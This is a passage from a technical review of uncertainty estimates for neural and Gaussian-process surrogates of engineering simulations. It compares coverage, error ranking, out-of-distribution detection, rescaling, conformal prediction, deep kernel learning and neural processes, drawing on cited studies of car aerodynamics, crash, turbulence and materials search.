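Most of the Gaussian process model's error bar came from an additional variance term, which training fitted to the errors that remained, so the comparison is not the clear win for the Gaussian process that it appears to be. The posterior standard deviation was less than a tenth of the total. The other two methods had no such term, although both could have had one. On the crash data, the z-RMS (ideally one) was 1.6 for the Gaussian process with the extra term, 4.7 without it, and 3.9 for dropout. The Gaussian process was therefore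 no better than dropout on that problem as a measure of epistemic uncertainty alone.

The ensemble was also at a disadvantage because it had only five members, which would raise the z-RMS to about 1.55 even if its predictive distribution were correct. The measured value on the fastbacks was 3.05, so the ensemble's small size explains only part of the high z-RMS.

An older comparison found the reverse ranking. Westermann and Evins (2020), in *Using Bayesian deep learning approaches for uncertainty-aware building energy surrogate models*, trained surrogates on 10,000 simulations of an office building, with 35 design parameters and 12 outputs, and tested them on another 3,000. A dropout network with a rate of 5% was well calibrated, while a sparse Gaussian process was overconfident and had nearly the same error bar for every design. But they had fixed the Gaussian process's noise at about 0.001%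 of the average output because this made its predictions much more accurate, and this left it almost no way to allow for errors that its posterior missed. They warn against generalising from their result and note that other methods can recalibrate such error bars.

Error bars can also be too wide. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained models to reproduce a formula used in turbulence modelling, with two inputs and three outputs. With 80,000 training examples, an exact Gaussian process had the best log-likelihood and a root-mean-square error of 0.00002, about a twentieth of the error of an ensemble of 40 small networks. However, it had the worst calibration of the five methods compared. Calibration was measured by the area between the predicted and observed frequencies, which is 0 at best and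 0.5 at worst. The Gaussian process scored 0.40, dropout 0.14 and the ensemble 0.10. The log-likelihood implies that the Gaussian process had a typical standard deviation of about 0.0003, more than ten times its typical error. Most designers would still prefer it, because even its oversized error bars were small.

### Finding the largest errors

An error bar of the wrong width can still show which predictions to check. Westermann and Evins ranked the test buildings by dropout's uncertainty and assumed that the simulator would replace the surrogate for the most uncertain 10%. For the heat supplied by a gas furnace, 90% of the surrogate's predictions had errors below 24.9% across all the test buildings, and below 18.9% across the buildings left to the surrogate.

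On the fastbacks, all three methods in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* usually gave wider error bars to points with larger errors. The rank correlation between error bar width and error was 0.73 for the Gaussian process with its extra term, 0.61 for its posterior alone, 0.56 for dropout and 0.55 for the ensemble. Dropout's intervals contained only half of the true values but were still useful for finding where on the car the prediction was poor.

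The ranking changed on the car-body crashes, where the correlation was 0.35 for dropout and 0.21 for the Gaussian process. The correlation for the Gaussian process's posterior alone was −0.10, so points with larger errors tended to have slightly smaller error bars. The Gaussian process was also much less accurate, with an error of 59.5 mm at the 185 points, compared with 30.5 mm for dropout.

Neither method gave wider error bars for the crashes that were hardest to predict. In two of the seven test runs the structure rebounded strongly. The Gaussian process's errors were 3.5 times as large on those two runs as on the other five, but its error bars were practically the same size. Dropout's errors were 1.8 times as large, while its error bars were 11% smaller. Seven runs are too few for a general conclusion, but an engineer would want to detect cases like these.

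Good error bars at individual points don't guarantee a good error bar for drag. The study compared the spread in drag across dropout passes, and across the ensemble's networks, with the spread expected if errors at different points were independent. The ensemble's spread was 15 to 22 times as large as under independence. Dropout's was only about 1.1 times as large, so its deviations at different points largely cancelled, possibly because the software drew a separate mask for each point. With dropout, an engineer would therefore see little uncertainty in drag even if the whole pressure field were too high. The study could not rank the methods on drag because the relation between drag uncertainty and drag error was too inconsistent for all of them.

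### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Gaussian processes have succeeded most clearly at detecting unfamiliar data. Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a surrogate for simulations that combine individual molecules with ordinary fluid flow. They trained it on the flow behind a cylinder, close to where vortices form. The unfamiliar data came from a region of the same flow where the vortices fade, a steady flow between two plates (Couette flow), and random numbers. The table gives the AUROC for separating each of these from familiar data.

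| Method | Fading vortices | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ensemble of six networks | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |

Dropout was only slightly better than guessing, but the comparison favored the Gaussian process. Ebert and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's kernel and length-scale to separate familiar from unfamiliar data as well as possible, but chose a dropout rate of 0.001 to preserve accuracy. At that rate, 77% of masks in a layer of 256 units would drop nothing, and estimating the spread from the few that do makes it noisy. Ebert and colleagues suggest that the low rate also made dropout less sensitive. The study used only five runs per data set and did not test the coverage of prediction intervals.

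Detecting unfamiliar data is also different from detecting errors. The Gaussian process gave its largest error bars to Couette flow, even larger than those for random numbers. It measured distance from the training data in the surrogate's learned, compressed description of the flow, and Couette flow lay far away. But this flow is simple and orderly, so a surrogate might predict it well. Ebert and colleagues warn that a Gaussian process can raise unnecessary alarms about such data.

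Their ensemble did much worse when they added a second network to predict how the flow changes over time. Its AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.72, while the Gaussian process scored 1.000 on all three data sets. The likely cause is that they trained all the second-stage networks on the output of a single autoencoder (the network that compresses the flow), then paired them with other autoencoders whose compressed descriptions did not match. The result is therefore weak evidence about ensembles in which each pair of networks trains together.

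Detection was harder with real design changes. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* took models trained on fastbacks and tested them on notchbacks, which have a fairly similar rear shape, and on estate cars, which differ more. The last column of the next table covers airfoils at steeper or shallower angles to the wind than any in training.

| Method | Notchbacks | Estate cars | Airfoils at new angles |
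|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, posterior only | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian process, total | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Dropout | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Ensemble | 0.56 | 0.88 | not tested |

No method reliably separated notchbacks from fastbacks, but this did little harm because the pressure errors on notchbacks were only about 4% or 5% larger. The ensemble was clearly best at detecting estate cars, even though its uncorrected intervals were much too narrow. On the airfoils, unfamiliar angles were easier to detect from the Gaussian process's posterior than from its total variance, so the extra term that had improved coverage made detection worse.

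Grogan and colleagues examined the same problem by training each method on only one of their turbulence formula's two regimes at a time. The table gives the total log-likelihood in millions (higher is better).

| Training data | Exact Gaussian process | Sparse Gaussian process | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regimes | 10.8 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| First regime only | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.9 | −1,174 |
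| Second regime only | 4.4 | −8.8 | 5.5 | −22,610 |

With one regime missing, the exact Gaussian process still had the smallest errors, but the ensemble had the best log-likelihood. The Gaussian process's error bars depended on distance from the training data, but its largest errors were not at the most distant points. The ensemble's error bars matched the pattern of errors better, although they were too narrow near the edge of the training region.

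Dropout's very large negative scores come from tiny error bars around wrong predictions. Grogan and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.001 in a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, so 96% of passes drop none of the 40 hidden units and nearly all passes give almost the same answer. This shows that the setting is unsafe, but it is weak evidence about dropout at ordinary rates. In the small synthetic test by Djupskås and colleagues, dropout's error bars did not widen in a gap in the data even at a rate of 0.15, so raising the rate may not be enough on its own.

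### Searching for better designs

Some engineers use error bars only to guide a search. Juhlin Onbeck and colleagues compared an ensemble, a Gaussian process and dropout in their search for materials that release a lot of oxygen. When the surrogates predicted oxygen capacity directly, the selected materials had an average capacity of 4.58% by weight with the ensemble, 4.51% with the Gaussian process and 4.50% with dropout. Selecting the same number of materials at random would give between 0.7% and 1.0%. All three methods therefore did far better than random selection, and the choice between them hardly mattered.

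Changing what the surrogate predicted had a much larger effect. Juhlin Onbeck and colleagues also trained ensembles and Gaussian processes to predict the set of energies that determines the capacity, then calculated the capacity from those predictions. The average rose to between 5.16% and 5.32%. These searches found 279 of the 281 materials with a capacity of at least 6%.

The error bars may differ despite the near-tie. In the simulation, the number of oxygen atoms a material can lose sets its maximum capacity. Among the materials the Gaussian process selected, 96.5% had a randomly drawn capacity above that maximum, compared with 86.2% for dropout and 51.0% for the ensemble. Capping the draws at the maximum raised the average to 5.13% for the Gaussian process and 4.84% for the ensemble. Adding this simple physical limit therefore improved the Gaussian process's search more than switching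 methods would have.

The study ran each strategy only five times, and the dropout network used different inputs than the other two surrogates. The study measured the success of the search, not the coverage of the intervals. A method with poor error bars can still do well in such a search if it ranks the best candidates near the top.

### Direct tests of variational autoencoders

None of these comparisons measures the uncertainty of a variational autoencoder. Ebert and colleagues used an autoencoder to compress the flow, but they don't describe it as variational. Juhlin Onbeck and colleagues used a related model, a Wasserstein autoencoder, to propose new materials, and ran one of its decoders repeatedly with dropout on.

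The vegetation surrogate of Ben Azizi and colleagues comes closer to a direct test, because they sampled $z$ and dropout masks in the same model. In the pixel-by-pixel version, coverage was about 7 points below its 90% target with random $z$ and about 7 points above it with dropout. Dropout had the higher log-likelihood, at 4.21 against 3.68. An ordinary convolutional network with dropout had a still higher log-likelihood of 5.36, with 99.3% coverage, so the latent variables brought no obvious benefit for the error bars.

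Ben Azizi and colleagues also combined a Gaussian process with the decoder of a variational autoencoder. The combined model was among their most accurate on a subset of the data, but accuracy does not show whether its intervals were reliable. The evidence here therefore doesn't rank all three methods by coverage on a single problem.

*Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (2024) tested whether dropout could fix the uncertainty of a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits. Uncertainty about the latent variables $z$ should have increased when the input image contained no useful information. The standard model did not represent this uncertainty properly, and adding dropout at rates of 0.2 or 0.5 did not help. The test concerns uncertainty about what an image contains, so the result may not apply to a surrogate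 that predicts a simulator's output.

### Why the rankings differ

The tests differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Problem | Inputs | Training data | Dropout rate | Gaussian process | Most favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building energy use | 35 | 10,000 simulations | 0.05 | Sparse, almost no noise | Dropout, for coverage |
| Turbulence formula | 2 | 80,000 examples | 0.001 | Exact and sparse | Ensemble, for log-likelihood with a regime missing |
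| Molecular flow | Flow field | Flow near a cylinder | 0.001 | Tuned for detection | Gaussian process, for detection |
| Car aerodynamics | Car shape | 3,252 simulations | Learned | Sparse, fitted error term | Gaussian process, for uncorrected coverage |
| Car-body crash | 33 | 135 simulations | Learned | Sparse, fitted error term | Dropout, for ranking errors |
| Bumper-beam crash | 2 | 85 simulations | Learned | None | Dropout, for coverage |

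Coverage seems to depend more on whether the model has a term fitted to its own errors than on which method it uses. The sparse Gaussian process was overconfident when Westermann and Evins fixed its noise term near zero, but it had the best uncorrected coverage on the fastbacks when training could adjust that term. A fair test should therefore give every method such a term or give it to none of them.

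The number of inputs affects the methods differently. With two inputs and 80,000 examples, neighbouring examples almost determine the output, so an exact Gaussian process can be extremely accurate. It can't use the raw shape of a car as easily, so it has to rely on features that a network has learned. If the network gives an unfamiliar car nearly the same features as a familiar one, there is almost no distance between them and the error bar stays small. Ensembles can have trouble with few inputs. The bumper beams varied in only two thicknesses, and nearly all the networks learned the same function. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* suggests that more varied shapes might make the networks disagree more, which would fit the ensemble's better performance on estate cars.

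Tuning can determine which method appears more reliable. A dropout rate chosen for accuracy tends to be low, which gives narrow error bars, while a Gaussian process kernel chosen to flag unfamiliar data will do well at flagging it. Both choices suit their purposes, but the resulting scores partly reflect how much each method was tuned and for what.

A method can have poor coverage and still do well on detection, because detection depends only on how the error bars rank by size. On the estate cars, the ensemble had the best AUROC even though its uncorrected coverage was 67%.

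### Correcting the intervals on held-out runs

Engineers can often repair the average width of the error bars without retraining the model. They set aside some simulator runs, compare the errors $e_i$ on those runs with the predicted standard deviations $\sigma_i$, and calculate

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

They then multiply every future standard deviation by $c$. In the drag example at the start, surrogate A had a typical error of 3 counts and a stated standard deviation of 1, so $c$ would be 3 and its intervals would match B's.

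*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* used 100 fastbacks, kept out of both training and the final test, to calculate a separate rescaling factor for each output. The factors were 1.2 to 1.4 for the Gaussian process, 2.6 to 3.4 for the ensemble and 3.6 to 5.0 for dropout. The next table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals before and after rescaling.

| Test cars | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble |
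|---|---|---|---|
| Fastbacks, before | 90.0% | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Fastbacks, after | 94.9% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Notchbacks, after | 92.7% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Estate cars, after | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.7% |

Rescaling removed nearly all of the difference on new fastbacks, so poor raw coverage is not a good reason to reject a method if enough held-out simulations are available. After rescaling, the choice should depend on accuracy, interval width and how well the error bars rank the errors. The Gaussian process still had the best log-likelihood of the three on every body style, although its coverage fell the most on unfamiliar cars.

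Conformal prediction replaces the formula for $c$ with a ranking, so it doesn't need the errors to be Gaussian. In a common version, the engineer calculates the ratio $|e_i|/\sigma_i$ for each of $n$ held-out runs and sorts the ratios. For 95% coverage, the engineer multiplies 0.95 by $n+1$, rounds up to a whole number $k$, and takes the $k$-th smallest ratio, $q$. The interval for a new design is

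$$\mu(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x).$$

If the new run comes from the same distribution as the held-out runs, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the sorted list. The chance that it is no larger than $q$ is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least 95%. With 100 held-out runs, $q$ is the 96th smallest ratio, and with 19 it is the largest.

Guaranteeing 95% coverage with a finite interval requires at least 19 runs. Using the largest of five ratios guarantees only 5/6, or 83%, coverage, and using the largest of eight guarantees 89%. The crash studies had five and fifteen runs outside their training sets, and an engineer would also need to keep some of these for testing. Counting every time step or mesh point as a separate run would not help, because points from the same run are not independent. To cover a whole displacement curve, the engineer can use the largest ratio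 along the curve as that run's single score.

Both corrections adjust average coverage, so coverage may still differ widely between designs. Suppose half of the designs are easy, with errors of standard deviation 1, and half are hard, with errors of standard deviation 5, but the model gives them all the same error bar. With plenty of held-out runs, conformal prediction gives an interval of ±8.2, which covers 95% of all designs, 100% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Rescaling with $c$ gives ±7.1, which covers 84% of the hard designs and 92% overall. The overall figure is below 95% because the combined errors are not Gaussian.

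The same limitation applies to the two rebounding crashes. Rescaling raised dropout's coverage at the 185 points from 46% to 98%, and the Gaussian process's from 83% to 93%, but neither method gave wider error bars on the two difficult runs than on the others. In the bumper test, rescaling might make the ensemble more useful than dropout, because the ensemble's networks were more accurate. But a factor large enough to correct the narrow bands on runs 16 and 37 would also widen the bands on the other three runs, which were already three to five times as wide.

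Conformal prediction loses its coverage guarantee when the type of design changes, because the new runs don't come from the same distribution. Multiplying all the error bars by a fixed factor fails for a similar reason, since it doesn't change the percentage by which they grow on the new designs. On the estate cars, the ensemble's pressure errors were 35% larger than on fastbacks, but its standard deviations were only 11% larger. For the Gaussian process the increases were 24% and 4%, and for dropout 18% and 3%. If errors doubled under a larger shift and the error bars grew by 10%, Gaussian intervals with 95% coverage on familiar designs would have only 72% coverage on the new ones.

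The problem was severe in the airfoil test, where the training angles ran from about −2.5° to 12.5° and the test angles lay up to 2.5° outside that range. After rescaling on familiar angles, the z-RMS at the new angles was 4.7 for the Gaussian process and 2.0 for dropout. Dropout's advantage is partly misleading, because its predictions were already poor at familiar angles. Its relative error was 0.18 there and 0.19 at the new angles, while the Gaussian process's error rose from 0.09 to 0.15.

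*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* recommends keeping separate sets of simulations for choosing the model, rescaling its error bars, testing it on familiar designs and testing it on the changes expected in use. An engineer who plans to use a surrogate trained on fastbacks for estate cars therefore needs to simulate some estate cars first.

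## What is gained by combining the methods?

The main hybrids of these methods all use a neural network to turn the data into a simpler form, which reduces the computation needed for error bars. The reduction can be very large, but the error bars are then only as good as the network's simplification.

### Error bars on compressed outputs

A field of 10,000 pressures rarely varies in 10,000 independent ways. The usual shortcut is the weighted sum of basis functions mentioned earlier, which Collins and colleagues write as

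$$y(x) \approx \mu + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\phi_k.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average field, and each $\phi_k$ is a fixed pattern, usually from principal component analysis. The engineer fits one small surrogate to each weight $w_k$. An autoencoder replaces the sum with a neural network decoder. The decoder may need fewer coordinates when a feature such as a shock wave moves across the field, because a sum of fixed patterns represents movement poorly.

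The table compares the computation for 1,000 simulator runs, each with a field of 10,000 values, when the compressed version has 10 coordinates.

| Approach | Matrices to factorise | Rows in each | Operations per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian process, location as an input | 1 | 10,000,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ |
| A separate Gaussian process for each value | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 × 10¹² |
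| Separate Gaussian processes, shared kernel | 1 | 1,000 | 3.3 × 10⁸ |
| A Gaussian process for each of 10 coordinates | 10 | 1,000 | 3.3 × 10⁹ |

Compression reduces the number of training runs from 10,000 to 10. On the processor assumed earlier, 100 training steps would take a third of a second instead of five and a half minutes, or, with 10,000 simulator runs, five and a half minutes instead of nearly four days. Sharing one kernel among all the values, as the parallel partial emulator does, takes even less computation. But with compression, each coordinate has its own length-scales, and an error in one coordinate shifts the whole field in a consistent way.

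Compressing the output also makes a dropout network smaller. If the last hidden layer has 1,000 units, the output layer needs 10,000 weights instead of ten million. However, if the decoder is non-linear, every dropout pass also needs a decoder pass. Compression does not reduce the number of simulator runs, and an autoencoder needs its own training run.

The added assumption is that the few coordinates contain everything that matters about the field. Collins and colleagues separate the error of the coordinate surrogates from the truncation error, which is the part of the field that the chosen patterns cannot represent. With $\Phi$ for the matrix of patterns and $v_k(x)$ for the predicted variance of each weight, the total covariance is

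$$\Sigma(x) = \Phi\,\mathrm{diag}\big(v_1(x), \dots, v_K(x)\big)\,\Phi^\top + \Sigma_{\mathrm{trunc}}.$$

Leaving out the second term can make the error bars far too narrow, even when the compression keeps nearly all the variance. Suppose each value in the field has a standard deviation of 1 across designs, and the ten coordinates capture 99% of the variance. The missing 1% has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the surrogates for the coordinates add an error of 0.05, the total error is 0.11, but an engineer who counts only the surrogate error reports 0.05. Nominal 95% intervals then contain the true value 62% of the time. More simulator runs make the coverage worse because they reduce only the surrogate error. When that error falls to 0.01, coverage drops to 15%.

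Keeping more coordinates reduces the truncation error, but Collins and colleagues warn that the later ones often describe fine or noisy variation that is hard to predict from the inputs. Adding them can make predictions worse, so they recommend using cross-validation to choose how many to keep.

### Adding back the autoencoder's error

The fusion surrogate of Anderson and colleagues shows this omission. Each simulation produced 28 scalar outputs, such as the neutron yield, and X-ray images of the imploding fuel capsule. An autoencoder compressed the scalars and images to 32 coordinates, a dropout network predicted those coordinates from the simulator's inputs, and the decoder converted the prediction from each dropout pass back into scalars and images. Anderson and colleagues treated the autoencoder as preprocessing and left its error out of the uncertainty.

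Anderson and colleagues chose the dropout rate by coverage in the 32 coordinates, because the outputs themselves are strongly correlated. Two of the outputs measure the time of the implosion, one from neutrons and one from X-rays, so they should nearly agree. In a simplified example, the two times stayed consistent when the team added typical errors to the coordinates and decoded the result, but some pairs were physically impossible when the team added errors directly to the outputs. For the images, errors added directly to the pixels averaged out and left almost no uncertainty about the shape of the implosion.

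Good coverage in the latent coordinates does not guarantee good coverage for the yield or the images, and the study did not measure coverage for either. Anderson and colleagues made the latent space as small as they could while keeping the reconstruction nearly perfect, so the reconstruction error missing from the predicted uncertainty may be small. But with 92,630 simulations, the dropout network's error may also be small, and coverage depends on the ratio of the two errors.

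Adding the error back needs no new simulations if some are already held out. The engineer passes each held-out output $y_i$ through the encoder $E$ and the decoder $D$ and stores the difference:

$$e_i = y_i - D(E(y_i)).$$

Each predicted sample is then a decoded draw plus one of these stored errors, chosen at random:

$$y^{(s)} = D(z^{(s)}) + e^{(s)}.$$

Collins and colleagues describe this resampling for fixed patterns, using errors from the training runs. For an autoencoder, errors from held-out runs are safer, because a large network may reconstruct its training examples better than new ones. Drawing a whole error field at once preserves the correlations between pixels and between the two implosion times. The method assumes that reconstruction errors are about equally large for all inputs, so it would understate the error for a design whose field is unlike any in the training set.

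Guth, Mojahed and Sapsis (2024), in *Quality measures for the evaluation of machine learning architectures*, compressed the bending load on a ship in heavy seas to 12 principal components. They compared Gaussian processes, dropout and ensembles on only the first component, so their scores do not measure the uncertainty of the full load over time.

Engineers can also compress the inputs, as Archbold and colleagues do. They fit the matrix that combines the inputs but keep only a single best estimate of it, so the error bars leave out uncertainty about which combination of inputs matters.

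### A Gaussian process on learned features

Deep kernel learning replaces the distance between two inputs by the distance between their features, the numbers that a neural network computes from them. If $g$ is the network and $k$ an ordinary kernel, the new kernel is

$$k_{\mathrm{deep}}(x, x') = k\big(g(x), g(x')\big).$$

Training adjusts the network's weights along with the length-scales, usually to maximise the marginal likelihood or a lower bound on it. A Gaussian process can then use inputs such as images or car shapes, for which ordinary distances mean little. Each error bar needs only one forward pass, whereas dropout or an ensemble needs several. The computation still grows with the cube of the number of examples, so most versions also use inducing points. The method also assumes that inputs with similar features have similar outputs.

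A network with many weights can satisfy this assumption on the training data without learning anything useful. Suppose four widely separated inputs have outputs of 1, −1, 1 and −1, with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. A kernel with a short length-scale treats them as independent, which gives a log marginal likelihood of −5.68. A network could instead map the two inputs with output 1 to one feature and the other two to a distant feature. The log marginal likelihood then rises to −0.76, even if the pattern arose by chance. Any new input that the network maps to either feature gets a standard deviation of 0.07 instead of about 1.

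About four-fifths of that gain comes from the determinant term of the marginal likelihood, the penalty meant to prevent overfitting. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk trace the problem to this term in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021). They prove that if training also fits the signal variance, the data-fit term equals $-n/2$ at the optimum for every kernel. Any remaining difference between kernels then comes from the determinant term, which improves as the training points become more correlated.

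Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that fit still matters because the fitted signal variance depends on how well the kernel matches the data. Otherwise, fitting an ordinary Gaussian process would always produce enormous length-scales. The four-point example partly supports them, because mapping all four inputs to the same feature would lower the log marginal likelihood to −197. But the need to fit the data does not prevent the network from sorting the inputs by their outputs, which is enough to make the error bars wrong.

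Ober and colleagues also found overfitting in experiments. On 200 points with one input, deep kernel learning gave a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, while the same network trained on squared error overfitted less. When they raised the batch size from 100 to 200 on photographs of faces labelled with age, the lower bound on the marginal likelihood improved from 1.03 to 1.43 per example, but the test log-likelihood fell from −4.7 to −10.4. They conclude that deep kernel learning often works because the training noise from small batches limits overfitting.

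Sampling many settings of the network's weights raised the test log-likelihood on the faces to 0.42, but an ordinary network with sampled weights scored 0.39, so the Gaussian process added little there. Sampling also loses the advantage of predicting in a single pass. Wilson and colleagues suggest other remedies, including training the network first and freezing it, or adding weight decay, but accept that the best choice depends on the problem.

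### Keeping unfamiliar inputs at a distance

The network may map unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones, which makes the error bars for the unfamiliar inputs too narrow. This is called feature collapse, and the fit to the training data does not reveal it.

The standard remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances:

$$a\,\|x - x'\| \le \|g(x) - g(x')\| \le b\,\|x - x'\|, \qquad a > 0.$$

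The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps the features from changing abruptly. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) aim for both with residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. Spectral normalisation limits how much each correction can change when the input changes. If the distance between two corrections is at most $c$ times the distance between their inputs, with $c$ below 1, then the distance between the layer's outputs is between $1-c$ and $1+c$ times the distance between the inputs.

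This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, two inputs a distance of 1 apart could end up anywhere between 0.001 and 58 apart. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit on each layer's weights to 3 because lower values reduced accuracy. At 3, the argument no longer guarantees any minimum distance. They acknowledge that the uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct, and that layers which reduce an image's resolution do not preserve distances.

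The remedy worked well in their tests anyway. They trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and used the uncertainty to detect house numbers.

| Method | AUROC | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel, no distance limits, older network | 0.498 | not given |
| Deep kernel with distance limits (inducing points on a grid) | 0.959 | 2 |
| Deep kernel with distance limits (10 free inducing points) | 0.958 | 1 |
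| Newer network, no Gaussian process | 0.932 | 1 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.967 | 5 |

The jump from 0.498 to 0.959 exaggerates the effect of the limits, because the first model also used an older type of network. The newer network scored 0.932 without any Gaussian process, so the combined model improved on it by only about 0.03. The version with free inducing points gave a more convincing result in a regression test on the effects of a medical treatment. Setting aside the most uncertain 10% of its predictions left an error of 0.48, compared with 0.91 when a random 10% were set aside.

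The remedy also conflicts with the reason engineers use learned features, which is that distances between raw inputs mean little. Because it preserves those distances, it could give a wide error bar to a harmless change in how a car's surface mesh is drawn.

A related method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, replaces inducing points with a fixed set of random features. Gillis and Trappenberg write that it matches the calibration and detection quality of a deep ensemble with little more computation than one forward pass. It still does not capture the disagreement between different networks that fit equally well. In the test above, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that it scored 0.940, lower than the ensemble. They also found that its error bars outside the training region became far too narrow as the training set grew from a thousand to a million examples, which did not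 happen with inducing points.

Results from the past year or so are mixed. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tested a Gaussian process with a deep kernel, which did not detect notchbacks. Its pressure error on fastbacks was 0.225, about the same as the 0.231 of the same type of network without a Gaussian process. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still guards against feature collapse, by adding distance limits to a model with many outputs. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) trains a deep kernel on data generated from a scientific theory. On recordings from neurons, its predictive distributions scored better than those of a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel.

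### Learning from many related data sets

Neural processes learn to map an entire data set to a prediction. The network trains on many tasks, each a small data set from a different function. Each task is split into a context set $C$, which the network receives as input, and a target set, whose outputs it must predict. Given the context set of a new task, the trained network returns a predictive distribution in one pass, without refitting weights or hyperparameters.

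Some versions include a latent variable $z$, as in a variational autoencoder. An encoder turns the context into a distribution over $z$, and a decoder predicts the output at any input:

$$p(y \mid x, C) = \int p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\, q_\phi(z \mid C)\, dz.$$

Here $z$ describes which function produced the data, not which output occurred. More simulator runs from the new task narrow the distribution of $z$, so the spread from $z$ can represent epistemic uncertainty, unlike most of the spread in an ordinary variational autoencoder. *Meta-learning for sample-efficient Bayesian optimisation of fed-batch processes* (2026) notes that the integral has no exact formula, so users approximate it, for example with several draws of $z$.

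The added assumption, which *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) states, is that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Suppose every task is a line through the origin, the slopes have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the observations have a noise variance of 1. If a new task gives an output of 5 at input 1, a perfectly trained neural process estimates a slope of 3.5 ± 0.7. If the new slope is really 10 and the observed output is 10, it estimates 6 ± 0.7. The error bar is no wider, although the estimate is almost six of its standard deviations below the true slope.

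Gathering the tasks can take far more simulation than fitting one surrogate. A thousand tasks with 50 runs each would need 50,000 simulator runs, or about three billion core-hours if each run took as much computing as a car simulation. The 500 notchbacks are a single task if the aim is to predict drag from shape. The method suits a company that already has simulations of many related products, or a family of simulators that run quickly. *Neural Operator Processes for Probabilistic Operator Learning under Partial Observations* (2026) applies the method to whole fields, predicting a distribution over the field from a few observed points.

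Prior-fitted networks avoid the computation that simulation requires by training on synthetic tasks. Mortimer, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* that these networks must then transfer from synthetic to real data. The choice of synthetic functions plays much the same role as the choice of kernel in a Gaussian process, and it can be wrong in the same way.

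The computation for a new task depends on how the network combines the context examples. The earliest neural processes averaged a summary of each example, which takes work proportional to the number of examples, $n$. *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (2026) traces the later versions, which use attention to weigh the examples differently for each prediction. Transformer versions also apply attention between the examples, which takes order $n^2$ work. With 10,000 examples, each layer makes 100 million comparisons, and these are repeated whenever a new simulator run is added. An exact Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters can also add a run in order $n^2$ operations, so the main advantage of the transformer versions over it is avoiding the order $n^3$ fit.

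Mortimer and colleagues reduce the computation for each new example to order $n$. Their network lets each example use only those that came before it, so it can store and reuse earlier calculations. Over a stream of $n$ examples, the total falls from order $n^3$ to order $n^2$. Its predictions were about as good as those of the standard transformer version, or better, on synthetic functions, tables of data and temperature records. The drawback is that its predictions now depend on the order of the examples, although the two networks updated their predictions with similar consistency in a test.

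Many neural processes, including the standard form of this one, predict each target independently given the context, so they give no covariance between two new designs. The user can get one by drawing an output for the first design, adding it to the context and then predicting the second. This takes one pass per design, and the result can depend on which design comes first. A Gaussian process gives this covariance directly, and it doesn't depend on the order of the designs.

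Neural processes, like deep kernels, can fail to preserve distances between inputs. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) applies the same kind of distance limits to the latent space. In a test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the related CIFAR-100 photographs as the unfamiliar data, limiting how much distances could shrink or stretch gave better calibration and better detection of unfamiliar data than spectral normalisation alone. The model was also faster than attention-based neural processes on a robot-arm data set with 21 inputs and 7 outputs.
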